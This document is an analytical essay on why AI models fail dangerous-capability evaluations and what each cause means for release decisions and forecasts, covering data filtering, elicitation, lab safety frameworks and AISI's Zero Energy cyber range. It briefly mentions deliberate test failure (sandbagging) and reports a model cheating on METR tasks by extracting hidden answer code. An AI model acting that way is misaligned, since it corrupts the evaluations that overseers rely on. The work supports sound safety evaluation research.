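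Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how much fine-tuning filtered models needed to match the loss of an otherwise identical unfiltered model on medical papers. The filter removed whole documents, which made up 20% of the training tokens. In a second condition, they applied an unlearning method to the filtered model after training. In a third, they interrupted pretraining every 50 steps for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table gives the fine-tuning tokens needed, in millions.

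| Parameters | Filtered only | Filtered, then unlearning | Filtered, with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The largest filtered model caught up with its unfiltered twin after 100,000 tokens, about 1/200,000 of its pretraining data, while O'Brien and colleagues' models had not caught up after 305 million. Much of the difference is probably due to how performance was measured. The first comparison used average loss on medical papers, which falls as soon as a model learns their style and common vocabulary. The unfiltered twin had seen little of either in its educational web pages. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models answered questions correctly, which requires knowing particular facts.

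The last column shows why slow relearning is a poor measure of what a model lacks. At about a billion parameters, suppression during pretraining multiplied the number of tokens needed to catch up by 20, although the architecture and the text removed by the filter were the same. A tester who knew only that the model learned medicine slowly might have concluded that it lacked capacity.

### Stand-in subjects and small models

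None of these experiments measures a dangerous ability directly. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, and O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of facts, not the planning or practical skill that real misuse might require. Even factual knowledge is hard to measure with multiple-choice questions. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about the subject, scores often rose. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the answer options.

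The two models are not perfectly matched either, because a filter also removes useful text and misses some of the text it should remove. Roland and colleagues simulated a poor filter by labelling only half of the training data. The filtered models then predicted the subjects they were meant to lack as well as an unfiltered model does after 85% of its training. Incomplete filtering therefore shrinks the measured gap between the models, and could hide the effect of missing data altogether.

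Results from models of at most 7 billion parameters may not hold for much larger ones. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses, or from material in its prompt. Models can learn some skills without any such examples. Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games in which no check occurred, then tested them on positions with the king in check. Among legal replies, these models ranked the human player's move first in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on all games. They had learned to choose good replies from games without checks, but often gave more probability to moves that ignored the check than to legal ones.

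## What the diagnosis changes in dangerous-capability evaluations

A model trained without hazardous biology fails questions about it for a known reason. Developers more often have to decide about models whose failures nobody has explained. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could cause serious harm or help someone cause it, for example by breaking into computer networks or developing a biological weapon. If the model fails, its developer can reason as follows:

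1. The model failed the tests for a dangerous ability.
2. So it does not have the ability.
3. So nobody can use it to cause harm that requires the ability.
4. So it is safe to release, as far as that harm is concerned.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed an argument from inability. The company could release a model with its ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from certain thresholds. OpenAI used similar reasoning in 2026 when it rated GPT-5.6's hacking ability below Critical, the highest level in its risk framework, because the model could find vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. OpenAI also strengthened the safeguards that block harmful activity, so it did not rely on this argument alone.

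If a model fails a test because its ability is latent, step 2 is false, and a better prompt alone may reveal the ability. If the model fails only because it lacks data, step 2 may be true, but step 3 becomes false as soon as someone supplies the data. A model might also fail deliberately, and its score would then be no evidence of inability.

### Who could close the gap

To judge step 3, a developer has to ask who could get the model to succeed at the task and what resources they would need. The table gives rough answers based mostly on the experiments in earlier sections.

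| What the model lacks | Who could supply it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| A good prompt, tools or enough tokens | Any user | From a few cents to a few hundred dollars per attempt |
| A few public facts | Any user with a search engine | Mostly the time needed to find them |
| Practice with the format, or training that overrides refusals | Anyone who can fine-tune the model | One to a few hundred good examples |
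| A broad body of knowledge | Someone with the weights and a large collection of text, or the developer | More than 305 million tokens for one model with 6.9 billion parameters |
| A training method that finds the solution | Anyone who can train the model and discovers the method | Unpredictable, and possibly very little computation |
| More parameters | A developer with a new training run | Close to the full cost of pretraining |

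Users can greatly improve a model's performance with software alone. The consultancy Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness (a program that runs the model and gives it tools) then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. The 17 failures were therefore poor evidence about what an attacker with such a harness could do.

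Users can often get around a single-pass architectural limit with a chain of thought or an outside program, so such a limit is a weaker basis for the argument than it may seem.

Training costs vary widely. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning run on hazardous biology took about 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million, or 1.3 × 10¹⁹, operations. If a rented graphics processor does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2.50 an hour, the run takes about nine hours of processor time and costs $22. Pretraining the same model on 550 billion tokens costs about $40,000. Pretraining a model with 100 times as many parameters on 50 times as much text would cost about $200 million. The $22 run left the filtered models below the level of the matching unfiltered model, so closing that gap costs more than $22, but perhaps far less than $40,000.

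Which of these costs matter depends on how the developer releases the model. A developer that hosts its model can refuse to let customers fine-tune it, or can monitor what they do. If it publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune them and the developer cannot take them back, so its safety argument has to cover training methods that nobody has invented yet.

Developers can also add skills to a model without training a new one from scratch. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber by training GPT-5.6 Sol further on specialized tasks such as finding unknown vulnerabilities. A finding that GPT-5.6 Sol lacks a hacking skill would not automatically apply to GPT-5.6-Cyber.

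Even a gap that only a new pretraining run can close gives limited protection, because other developers are training new models too. The Decoder reported on a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models from four to five months earlier on 70 hacking tasks. They were further behind on simulations of whole networks. AISI cautions that the study does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

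### Does heavy fine-tuning overstate the risk?

Evaluators could fine-tune every model before testing it. One objection is that this teaches the model things that real attackers could not teach it, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. For example, a government laboratory may have biologists who can write hundreds of worked solutions to train the model on. An attacker with enough expertise to write those solutions would have little need for the model.

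The objection that fine-tuning overestimates the attacker matters when the fine-tuned model passes the test, but it matters little when the model still fails. If generous training has not produced the ability, an attacker with less data and less skill is unlikely to produce it, so overestimating the attacker strengthens the argument that the model is safe because it lacks the ability.

OpenAI used this reasoning in 2025, before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models. Researchers led by Eric Wallace fine-tuned gpt-oss with reinforcement learning to make it as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The training included web browsing for the biology tasks and practice exercises for hacking. The fine-tuned models still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High risk level. They also did not substantially advance what open models could already do. These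 results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

Such a study can still miss an ability, as fine-tuning did with the tougher password lock. OpenAI's conclusion therefore holds only for the methods its researchers tried, and for stronger methods that would raise the fine-tuned scores by less than the gap to a dangerous level.

When a fine-tuned model passes, evaluators need to find out what the training contributed. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warns that elicitation overestimates ability if testers use the same tasks for elicitation and for the final test. AISI therefore keeps the two sets separate. That prevents a model from passing by memorising answers, but the training may still have taught the model a skill it previously lacked.

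Evaluators would do better to test the model several times, each time with the resources of a different attacker. One test could use only prompts that a novice might write, another could add fine-tuning on public data within a fixed budget, and a third could add material written by experts. If the model passes only the third test, the risk comes mainly from people who have such material. Evaluators should publish the amount and source of the training data along with the score.

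### How evaluators try to draw out abilities

AISI has standardized this work in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. The protocol lists techniques such as prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and scaffolding, which is software that guides the model through a long task. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would.

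In its checklist, the institute asks researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test answers from leaking into the elicitation, and fix obvious malfunctions. They must also report attempts that did not help, so that colleagues do not repeat them. The institute wants elicitation to reflect attackers with different levels of technical ability, expert knowledge and access to computing power. To represent an inexperienced attacker, it suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations between inexperienced users and AI systems.

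The way AISI previously decided how thoroughly to test a model is a problem for the argument from inability. *Early lessons* describes three tiers of testing. The light tier is automated and takes a few days, the standard tier adds manual work to draw out abilities, and the most thorough tier can include weeks of expert testing. Evaluators move to a more thorough tier when a lighter one produces concerning or surprising results. A model with a latent ability could therefore fail the light tests, raise no concern and never get the tests that would reveal the ability. AISI itself lists false negatives in the lighter tiers as an open question.

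METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous autonomy, has asked evaluators since 2024 to look at the failures that remain after elicitation. Its guidelines separate real failures from spurious ones, such as refusals and trouble with a tool's format, that modest further work could fix. Counting spurious failures as inability would understate what the model can do.

METR's estimate of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do depended heavily on how it scored cheating. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model sometimes cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. When METR (2026) counted cheating as failure, the time horizon was about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate was over 270 hours, well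 beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. A run in which the model cheated does not show whether it could have done the task honestly, so the lower figure is weak evidence that the model is unable to do longer tasks.

### What the companies' frameworks require

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it remains the foundation of the company's approach. OpenAI aims to test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best scaffolding available, to approximate what the attackers it has in mind could get from the model. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the company saying that it treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capabilities.

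A lower bound can't justify a claim of inability unless the developer also knows how far above it the model's real ability might be. That depends on why the model failed. The gap could be large if the only problem was a limit of ten million tokens, but it is probably smaller if the model failed after generous fine-tuning, long runs and many attempts.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, no longer names the tests that will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks instead for strong arguments that cover particular kinds of attackers. For known chemical and biological weapons, these are people with basic technical backgrounds. For new weapons, the attacker is a well-resourced team, perhaps with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The arguments also have to cover stolen and modified weights,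 so a failure that fine-tuning could fix gives little reassurance.

Anthropic treats sabotage by AI systems themselves somewhat differently. While the risk is "merely plausible", the case for safety may "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to add monitoring, restrictions on what models can do inside a company, and evidence about how those models tend to behave. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow all of them if its competitors do not.

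Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) describes starting with early-warning evaluations, then analyzing the model's capabilities more broadly and judging whether the risk is acceptable. It also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. The decision therefore depends less on a single failed test, because a model wrongly judged incapable would still have some safeguards.

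Not every company has committed to elicitation. An earlier edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed seven companies whose policies included this commitment, including all three discussed here. Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA also had safety policies but were not on that list.

### What outside evaluators need

An outsider needs more than a chat window to find the cause of a failure. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) divides the options into access to the model, information about it, and time.

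With black-box access, evaluators can send prompts and read the answers. This is enough for few-shot and open-book probes, especially if the company also provides a version without safety training and shows the full chain of thought. Grey-box access adds the probabilities the model gives to each token and fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data, which allows the small runs described earlier. White-box access adds the model's internal states and the freedom to change the training objective. Evaluators would need that freedom to add a training signal, as Bai and colleagues did for multiplication.

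Evaluators cannot determine from any of this what the model saw in training. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of disclosure. At the lowest, a company names the topics and websites it excluded. At the middle level, it gives the proportion of text on topics that have both harmless and dangerous uses. At the highest, evaluators can run controlled searches of the training data. Only the highest level would let them count examples as researchers do with public datasets.

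Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels. The lowest offers black-box access and minimal information, and might suit a minor update. The highest offers white-box access and comprehensive information, and suits cases where capabilities have increased sharply or the decision to release depends on the test results. The argument from inability makes that decision depend on the test results, so by this standard it requires the highest level.

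Time is often the tightest constraint. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. That leaves little time to build special scaffolding, repeat failed runs or prepare training data. Companies have reasons to be cautious about giving access, because evaluators could leak trade secrets and their fine-tuning data could help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with secure interfaces, confidentiality agreements and supervised access.

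### Published failures of older models

Many people who make decisions about AI learn its limits from academic papers, which often test weaker models than the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this gap in *Frontier Lag* (first published in May 2026, revised in September). They searched 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They compared the tested models with the strongest public model at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

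The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. The gap's existence is more certain than its size, because only 18.4% of the full texts stated when the tests took place. Among the 746 papers that stated a test date and had a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points.

The papers also left out information needed to diagnose a failure. Only 21.2% of the full texts on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on or off. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Someone who reads that "AI fails at diagnosis" cannot tell whether the model was too small, poorly prompted or old.

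Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat the tests with newer models, so their audit does not show that any particular conclusion is wrong. The audit also looked at applied research, not safety evaluations. But anyone who cites such papers as evidence that AI lacks a dangerous skill should first check the model, the settings and the date.

### The network GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) illustrates how quickly a claim of inability can go out of date. It describes Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. AISI had deliberately left a route for the model to find in earlier simulations, but not in this one.

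A model started on a computer with access to the network but no login details. Its only instruction was to obtain the scrambled administrator password that controls the research systems. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the median time and cost of a successful run.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
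| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to hold for much longer. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations.

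The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and one of Windows' protections for passwords was off for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services they should have had to break into first. The results therefore don't measure what a member of the public could do to a well-defended company.

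An outsider can still narrow down why GPT-5.6 Sol failed. The two later models succeeded, so the task was possible with the tools provided. Refusals are an unlikely cause because the safeguards were off. The model also did not lack basic hacking skills. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the outside testing company Irregular, reports that it solved all 22 medium and hard single-skill challenges at least once, and 7 of 11 longer scenarios. The model also found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in real systems.

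Its weakness probably lay in combining such skills, or in finding new methods when known ones failed. Small differences in reliability may have contributed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates on single vulnerability challenges of 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. An agent with an 85% chance of success at each step would complete a 20-step attack in only 4% of runs, though real agents can retry.

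Repeated failures also don't mean that the chance of success was zero. If GPT-5.6 Sol had 12 attempts, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, its true success rate could have been as high as 22%, because a model with that rate would fail all 12 about one time in twenty. An attacker can make more attempts than an evaluator. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute also said the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. More tokens had helped before on an easier simulated network, where the success rate kept rising with the amount of computation. The Decoder reported that even the best models' success rates had not levelled off.

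The results do not show whether GPT-5.6 Sol lacked parameters, data, a suitable training method or good elicitation. The newer models may differ from it in size, data and training method, and outsiders do not know how. Comparing two products is much less informative than comparing O'Brien and colleagues' twin models, which differed only in their training text.

To narrow down the cause, the institute or OpenAI could rerun GPT-5.6 Sol with several times as many tokens, then with the tools that the Astra models had built. If it succeeded with the tools, its difficulty had been in inventing them. They could also test GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on the same model. If that version succeeded, further training would have been enough to close the gap, so a shortage of parameters could not have been the cause.

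Someone who had read only Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra itself could easily have expected the model to fail against Zero Energy. Irregular had concluded that the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". That finding may be compatible with the December result, since Zero Energy had weaknesses that a fully hardened target might not have.

OpenAI had already stopped relying on a lack of dangerous capability to justify releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. Before the release, it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached its Critical level, which includes the ability to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. OpenAI later rated the model Critical and released it with tighter safeguards, so the case for releasing it depends on whether those safeguards work.

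For GPT-5.6 Sol, the cause of failure still matters. If more tokens or a better prompt would have let the model succeed, OpenAI's rating was probably too low, and the risk was present from release. If success required new training, the rating may have been right for that model, but it gave no assurance about its successor.

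## What the diagnosis changes in forecasts

How long a failure lasts depends on what has to change before the model can succeed. A latent capability stays hidden only until someone finds the right prompt or tool. A data gap closes when someone collects, writes or generates the missing material, which may take only months if the task is valuable. A shortage of parameters closes as developers spend more on computation, so a forecaster can use the trend in spending to estimate when it will end. A learnability failure ends when someone finds a training method that works, and nobody can reliably predict when that will happen.

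An architectural limit lasts until developers change the design or find a workaround. For many tasks, a chain of thought or an outside tool is already a workaround, so forecasters should specify whether the model may use either.

### A forecast for each cause

Suppose that in December 2026 every leading model fails a certain accounting task, and a forecaster wants to estimate the probability that some model will succeed within one, three or five years. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

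For four of the causes, assume that a fix which has not yet arrived is equally likely to arrive in any given month, with a median wait of h years. The probability of success within t years is then

P(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/h)

If models fail a task because they have too few parameters, the forecaster might assume that the task needs 3 to 32 times as many as today's models have. If training text grows in proportion, training computation grows with the square of the parameter count, so the task needs about 10 to 1,000 times as much computation. If training computation for leading models grows fourfold a year, reaching that level takes 1.7 to 5 years, and the forecaster treats every date in this range as equally likely.

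The forecaster also gives each cause a weight, the probability that it is the true one. The overall forecast is the weighted average of the five separate forecasts. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Cause | Assumption | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Weight before testing | Weight after a flat fine-tuning run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent capability | Median wait of 3 months | 94 | 100 | 100 | 25 | 4 |
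| Too little exposure | Median wait of 1 year | 50 | 88 | 97 | 35 | 29 |
| Learnability failure | Median wait of 3 years | 21 | 50 | 69 | 15 | 25 |
| Too few parameters | 10 to 1,000 times the computation | 0 | 40 | 100 | 15 | 25 |
| Architectural limit | Median wait of 6 years | 11 | 29 | 44 | 10 | 17 |
| Overall, before testing | | 45 | 72 | 89 | | |
| Overall, after a flat run | | 25 | 57 | 82 | | |

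The last column shows the weights after a diagnostic test in which evaluators fine-tune a leading model on a few hundred solved examples and its score does not change. We assume this result would occur 10% of the time if the ability were latent, 50% of the time if the model lacked data (a small run may supply too little), and always for the other three causes. Multiplying each original weight by its percentage and rescaling the results to total 100% gives the new weights.

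After the flat run, the one-year forecast falls from 45% to 25%, but the five-year forecast falls only from 89% to 82%, because five years is long enough for most of the causes to disappear. The five-year figure depends heavily on how fast computation grows. If it only doubled each year, the chance of closing a size gap within five years would fall from 100% to 25%, and the overall forecast after the flat run to 63%. Fine-tuning smaller models, as Snell and colleagues did, could replace the guess about the required scale with an estimate.

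A failure can also have both causes. If the accounting task needs more data and more parameters, and the two fixes arrive independently, the three-year forecast is 0.88 × 0.40, or 35%, which is lower than for either cause alone.

### What better-chosen text can buy

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measured how much a developer gains by choosing existing web text to suit particular tests. Its method has four steps:

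1. Take practice questions from the chosen benchmarks and a sample of 10 million web documents, and convert each into a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. For each question, rank the documents by similarity. Score each document by the best rank it gets from any question.
3. Train a small, fast classifier to recognise the top tenth of the sample, then use it to score the whole collection.
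4. Keep the highest-scoring text, normally 10% of the tokens, and pretrain a model on it.

The researchers trained more than 500 models and expressed the gain as a compute multiplier. A multiplier of 2 means a model reaches the same score with half the computation. If computation grows fourfold a year, a multiplier of m saves log m / log 4 years of waiting. The table compares the selected text with unfiltered text from the same collection.

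| Benchmark | Compute multiplier | Waiting time saved |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 10.4 | 20 months |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 9.5 | 19 months |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 5.2 | 14 months |
| WebQuestions (facts) | 2.8 | 9 months |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 1.8 | 5 months |
| Average of ten benchmarks | 4.7 | 13 months |

The comparison with good existing filters is more realistic because developers already filter their text. In that comparison, the average multiplier was 1.8 to 2.8, equivalent to five to nine months. The paper suggests that selection helps most when the relevant information is in particular documents, as it is for school science, and least when a skill depends on language in general.

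Each model's architecture and size stayed the same, so the gain came from the text. Leaked test answers probably don't explain the gain, because removing web text that overlapped with the test questions lowered the average score by only 0.2 points. Some of the gain could still come from familiarity with the style of the questions.

Choosing training text to raise a model's score on one test can lower its scores on others. A model trained on text chosen for WinoGrande scored 27.7% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, while one trained on text chosen for MMLU scored 53.0%. Even when the researchers chose text for all ten benchmarks together, the model averaged 44.2% on 39 other tests, compared with 46.3% for a model trained on text from an ordinary filter. A forecaster should therefore expect developers to close the gaps they care about first, and perhaps to widen a few others.

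The best amount of filtering also changes with scale. Models trained with 10²⁰ FLOP did best on the top 3% of the text, and the researchers estimate that at 10²³ FLOP the best share is about 30%. They fitted the percentage to keep as

F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ · C^0.25

where C is training computation in FLOP. The larger models seem to learn more from varied, noisier text. Extended far beyond the tested range, the formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, where filtering would no longer help at all. The researchers warn that another curve might fit better at such scales. Still, the trend is a reason not to assume that a multiplier measured on small models will hold for the largest ones. It also concerns only the selection of existing text. Where the web contains almost nothing on a task, newly written examples could help much more, as they did for several of the grammar constructions.

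### Limits of design, or limits of data so far

Researchers disagree about what persistent failures mean. In papers from 2025, Ingram and Merritt blamed the architecture for transformers' failures on ARC puzzles, while Allen-Zhu blamed most failures in complex reasoning on training data, which developers can improve. Yiyou Sun of the University of California, Berkeley, who led a study in which the best model passed 24% of a set of real job tasks, said in The College Fix's *Far from human level* that AI models "still lack practical experience". He expects many of the limitations to shrink as developers work on them, but thinks it is too early to judge the rate of progress.

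OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model has since scored 98.5% on the first version of the ARC benchmark and 95.0% on the second. On the third, which tests how models explore unfamiliar interactive environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. A forecast that ARC would stay out of reach for products built on transformers would have been wrong. Ingram and Merritt's evidence came from small models that produced a whole grid without a chain of thought. Their claim could still be true of those models, but it was a poor guide to what a large model could do when it was able to reason before answering.

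Two other benchmarks, FrontierMath and the Remote Labor Index, have records with dates. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's, and the score is the percentage of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

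| Benchmark | Date | System | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | Best at launch | About 5 |
| | 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13 |
| | March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38 |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6 |
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | Best at launch | 2.5 |
| | Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3 |
| | Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 |
| | Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 |
| | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 |

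The first FrontierMath score comes from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the next two from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the last from OpenAI. The last score is on a revised set of problems, so it is not perfectly comparable with the earlier ones. The first four Remote Labor Index scores come from Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the fifth from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

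These records are evidence for causes that developers can remove quickly. Using the waiting times from the accounting example, the probability of a fix within 14 months is 55% if the problem is missing data and 13% if it is an architectural limit. Solving Tier 4 in that time would therefore multiply the odds of missing data, relative to an architectural limit, by about four. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because people tend to discuss the benchmarks that were solved quickly. A fairer test would follow a list of failures chosen in advance, including those that persist.

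### Why a higher score does not reveal its cause

Neither record shows which obstacle went away, because developers change many things between one model and the next. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and mentions "targeted training for professional environments". The newsletter Latent Space calls the model "lightly looped", which would normally mean that it runs some of its layers more than once for each token. If so, the architecture also changed in a way that loosens the limit on how much the model can compute in one pass, and both sides of the dispute could cite the result as support. It is also unclear which obstacle went away when the Astra models succeeded against the network that GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into.

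For the Remote Labor Index, the test conditions changed as well. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the models behind the 15.8% result worked in professional coding tools extended to operate graphical programs, on a machine with more than 30 applications, for up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each result as a demanding client would, and the first then revised it. Some of the rise from 2.5% could therefore come from better elicitation. Running the best agent from October 2025 in the newer set-up would show how much.

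Outsiders can sometimes rule out leaked answers as the explanation for a model's score. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of Tier 4's 48 problems, with their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. With so few problems the difference may be chance, but it is the opposite of what leaked answers would produce. The result does not rule out that the model succeeded because it was trained on other advanced mathematics.

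A new test can serve the same purpose. Epoch checked whether models play the video game Slay the Spire well only because so much text about it exists (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs at the hardest setting of the original and 35% at the hardest setting of a sequel released in 2026. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the scores are not directly comparable, but knowledge of the first game cannot fully explain the model's success.

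The pattern of gains across subjects is a weaker clue. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall and set a record in mathematics, but trailed it in software engineering. More computation alone would tend to improve results in many subjects together, so the uneven results suggest that the two companies emphasized different data or training. To confirm this, a developer would have to retrain one model with only the data changed, then another with only the size changed. No company has published such a comparison for these models.

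### Epoch's office work, a failure without a diagnosis

Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart report that in the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model got roughly the background information a new employee would have, its own workspace, and one attempt per task with no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a top score of 65%, shared by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The score is the percentage of the staff's quality criteria that the work met, and anything below 100% would have needed revision.

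In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that no model met the standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings.

These failures could have several causes. In one task from October, GPT-6 Astra gave the models in its pilot experiment too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported this as a key finding about the models. It may have lacked practice in running experiments, or it may have been able to spot the mistake if asked to check. In another task, Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart, so examples in the prompt were not enough. Missing context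 is another possible cause. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* points out that AI often cannot answer a simple email because it does not know what the people involved discussed earlier.

Forecasts of when these failures will end are currently made without diagnosing their cause. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho describes trying to automate his own tasks in February 2026 and forecasts when AI will succeed at them. One task was to move an article from Google Docs to two websites, where the AI had trouble with the footnotes. Ho gave it a 10% chance of success by the end of 2026 and 50% by mid-2028. If the model only lacked training on one website's editor, those dates look late, since a developer could supply that training quickly.

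The following tests would narrow down the cause. Epoch would need to keep the model version, tools and grading the same throughout.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | Supply the files, past discussions and unwritten rules that an experienced colleague knows | The work meets the standard with no other change |
| Latent capability | Allow ten attempts, more tokens and a checklist of common mistakes | At least some attempts meet the standard |
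| Too little exposure | Fine-tune on past projects, including drafts and corrections, then test on a different kind of project | A gain that carries over and grows with the number of projects |
| Too few parameters | Compare several sizes of one model family trained on the same text, before and after equal practice | A steady rise with size in both cases |
| Learnability failure | Train the same model with feedback on each stage of a project, then test it without that help | A clear gain where feedback on finished work gave none |
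| Architectural limit | Vary how much the model must work out before it writes anything, then allow written steps | Failure beyond a certain amount, which written steps remove |

Staff should choose the best of the ten attempts, because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. If staff find an acceptable attempt but the model picks a worse one, the model can produce acceptable work but cannot identify it. More attempts would then help only if a better judge chose among them.

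Epoch could also give a model a correct result for one stage of a project and see whether it completes the rest. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a related test in which agents had to find a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Their best efforts achieved 15% of that technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Giving the agents the unseen paper's main idea would similarly show whether they had failed to think of a good technique or failed to make one work.

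The remaining failures may be getting harder to test this way. Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* in November that the model's weaknesses were no longer simple errors, which made them harder to describe. Eleven hand-graded tasks are also too few to detect small gains or to provide both training and test material. Fine-tuning and comparing model sizes would require either help from developers or open models, which in October struggled even with the well-defined tasks. But with ordinary access, Epoch could test for missing context and latent capability, the two causes that would disappear soonest.
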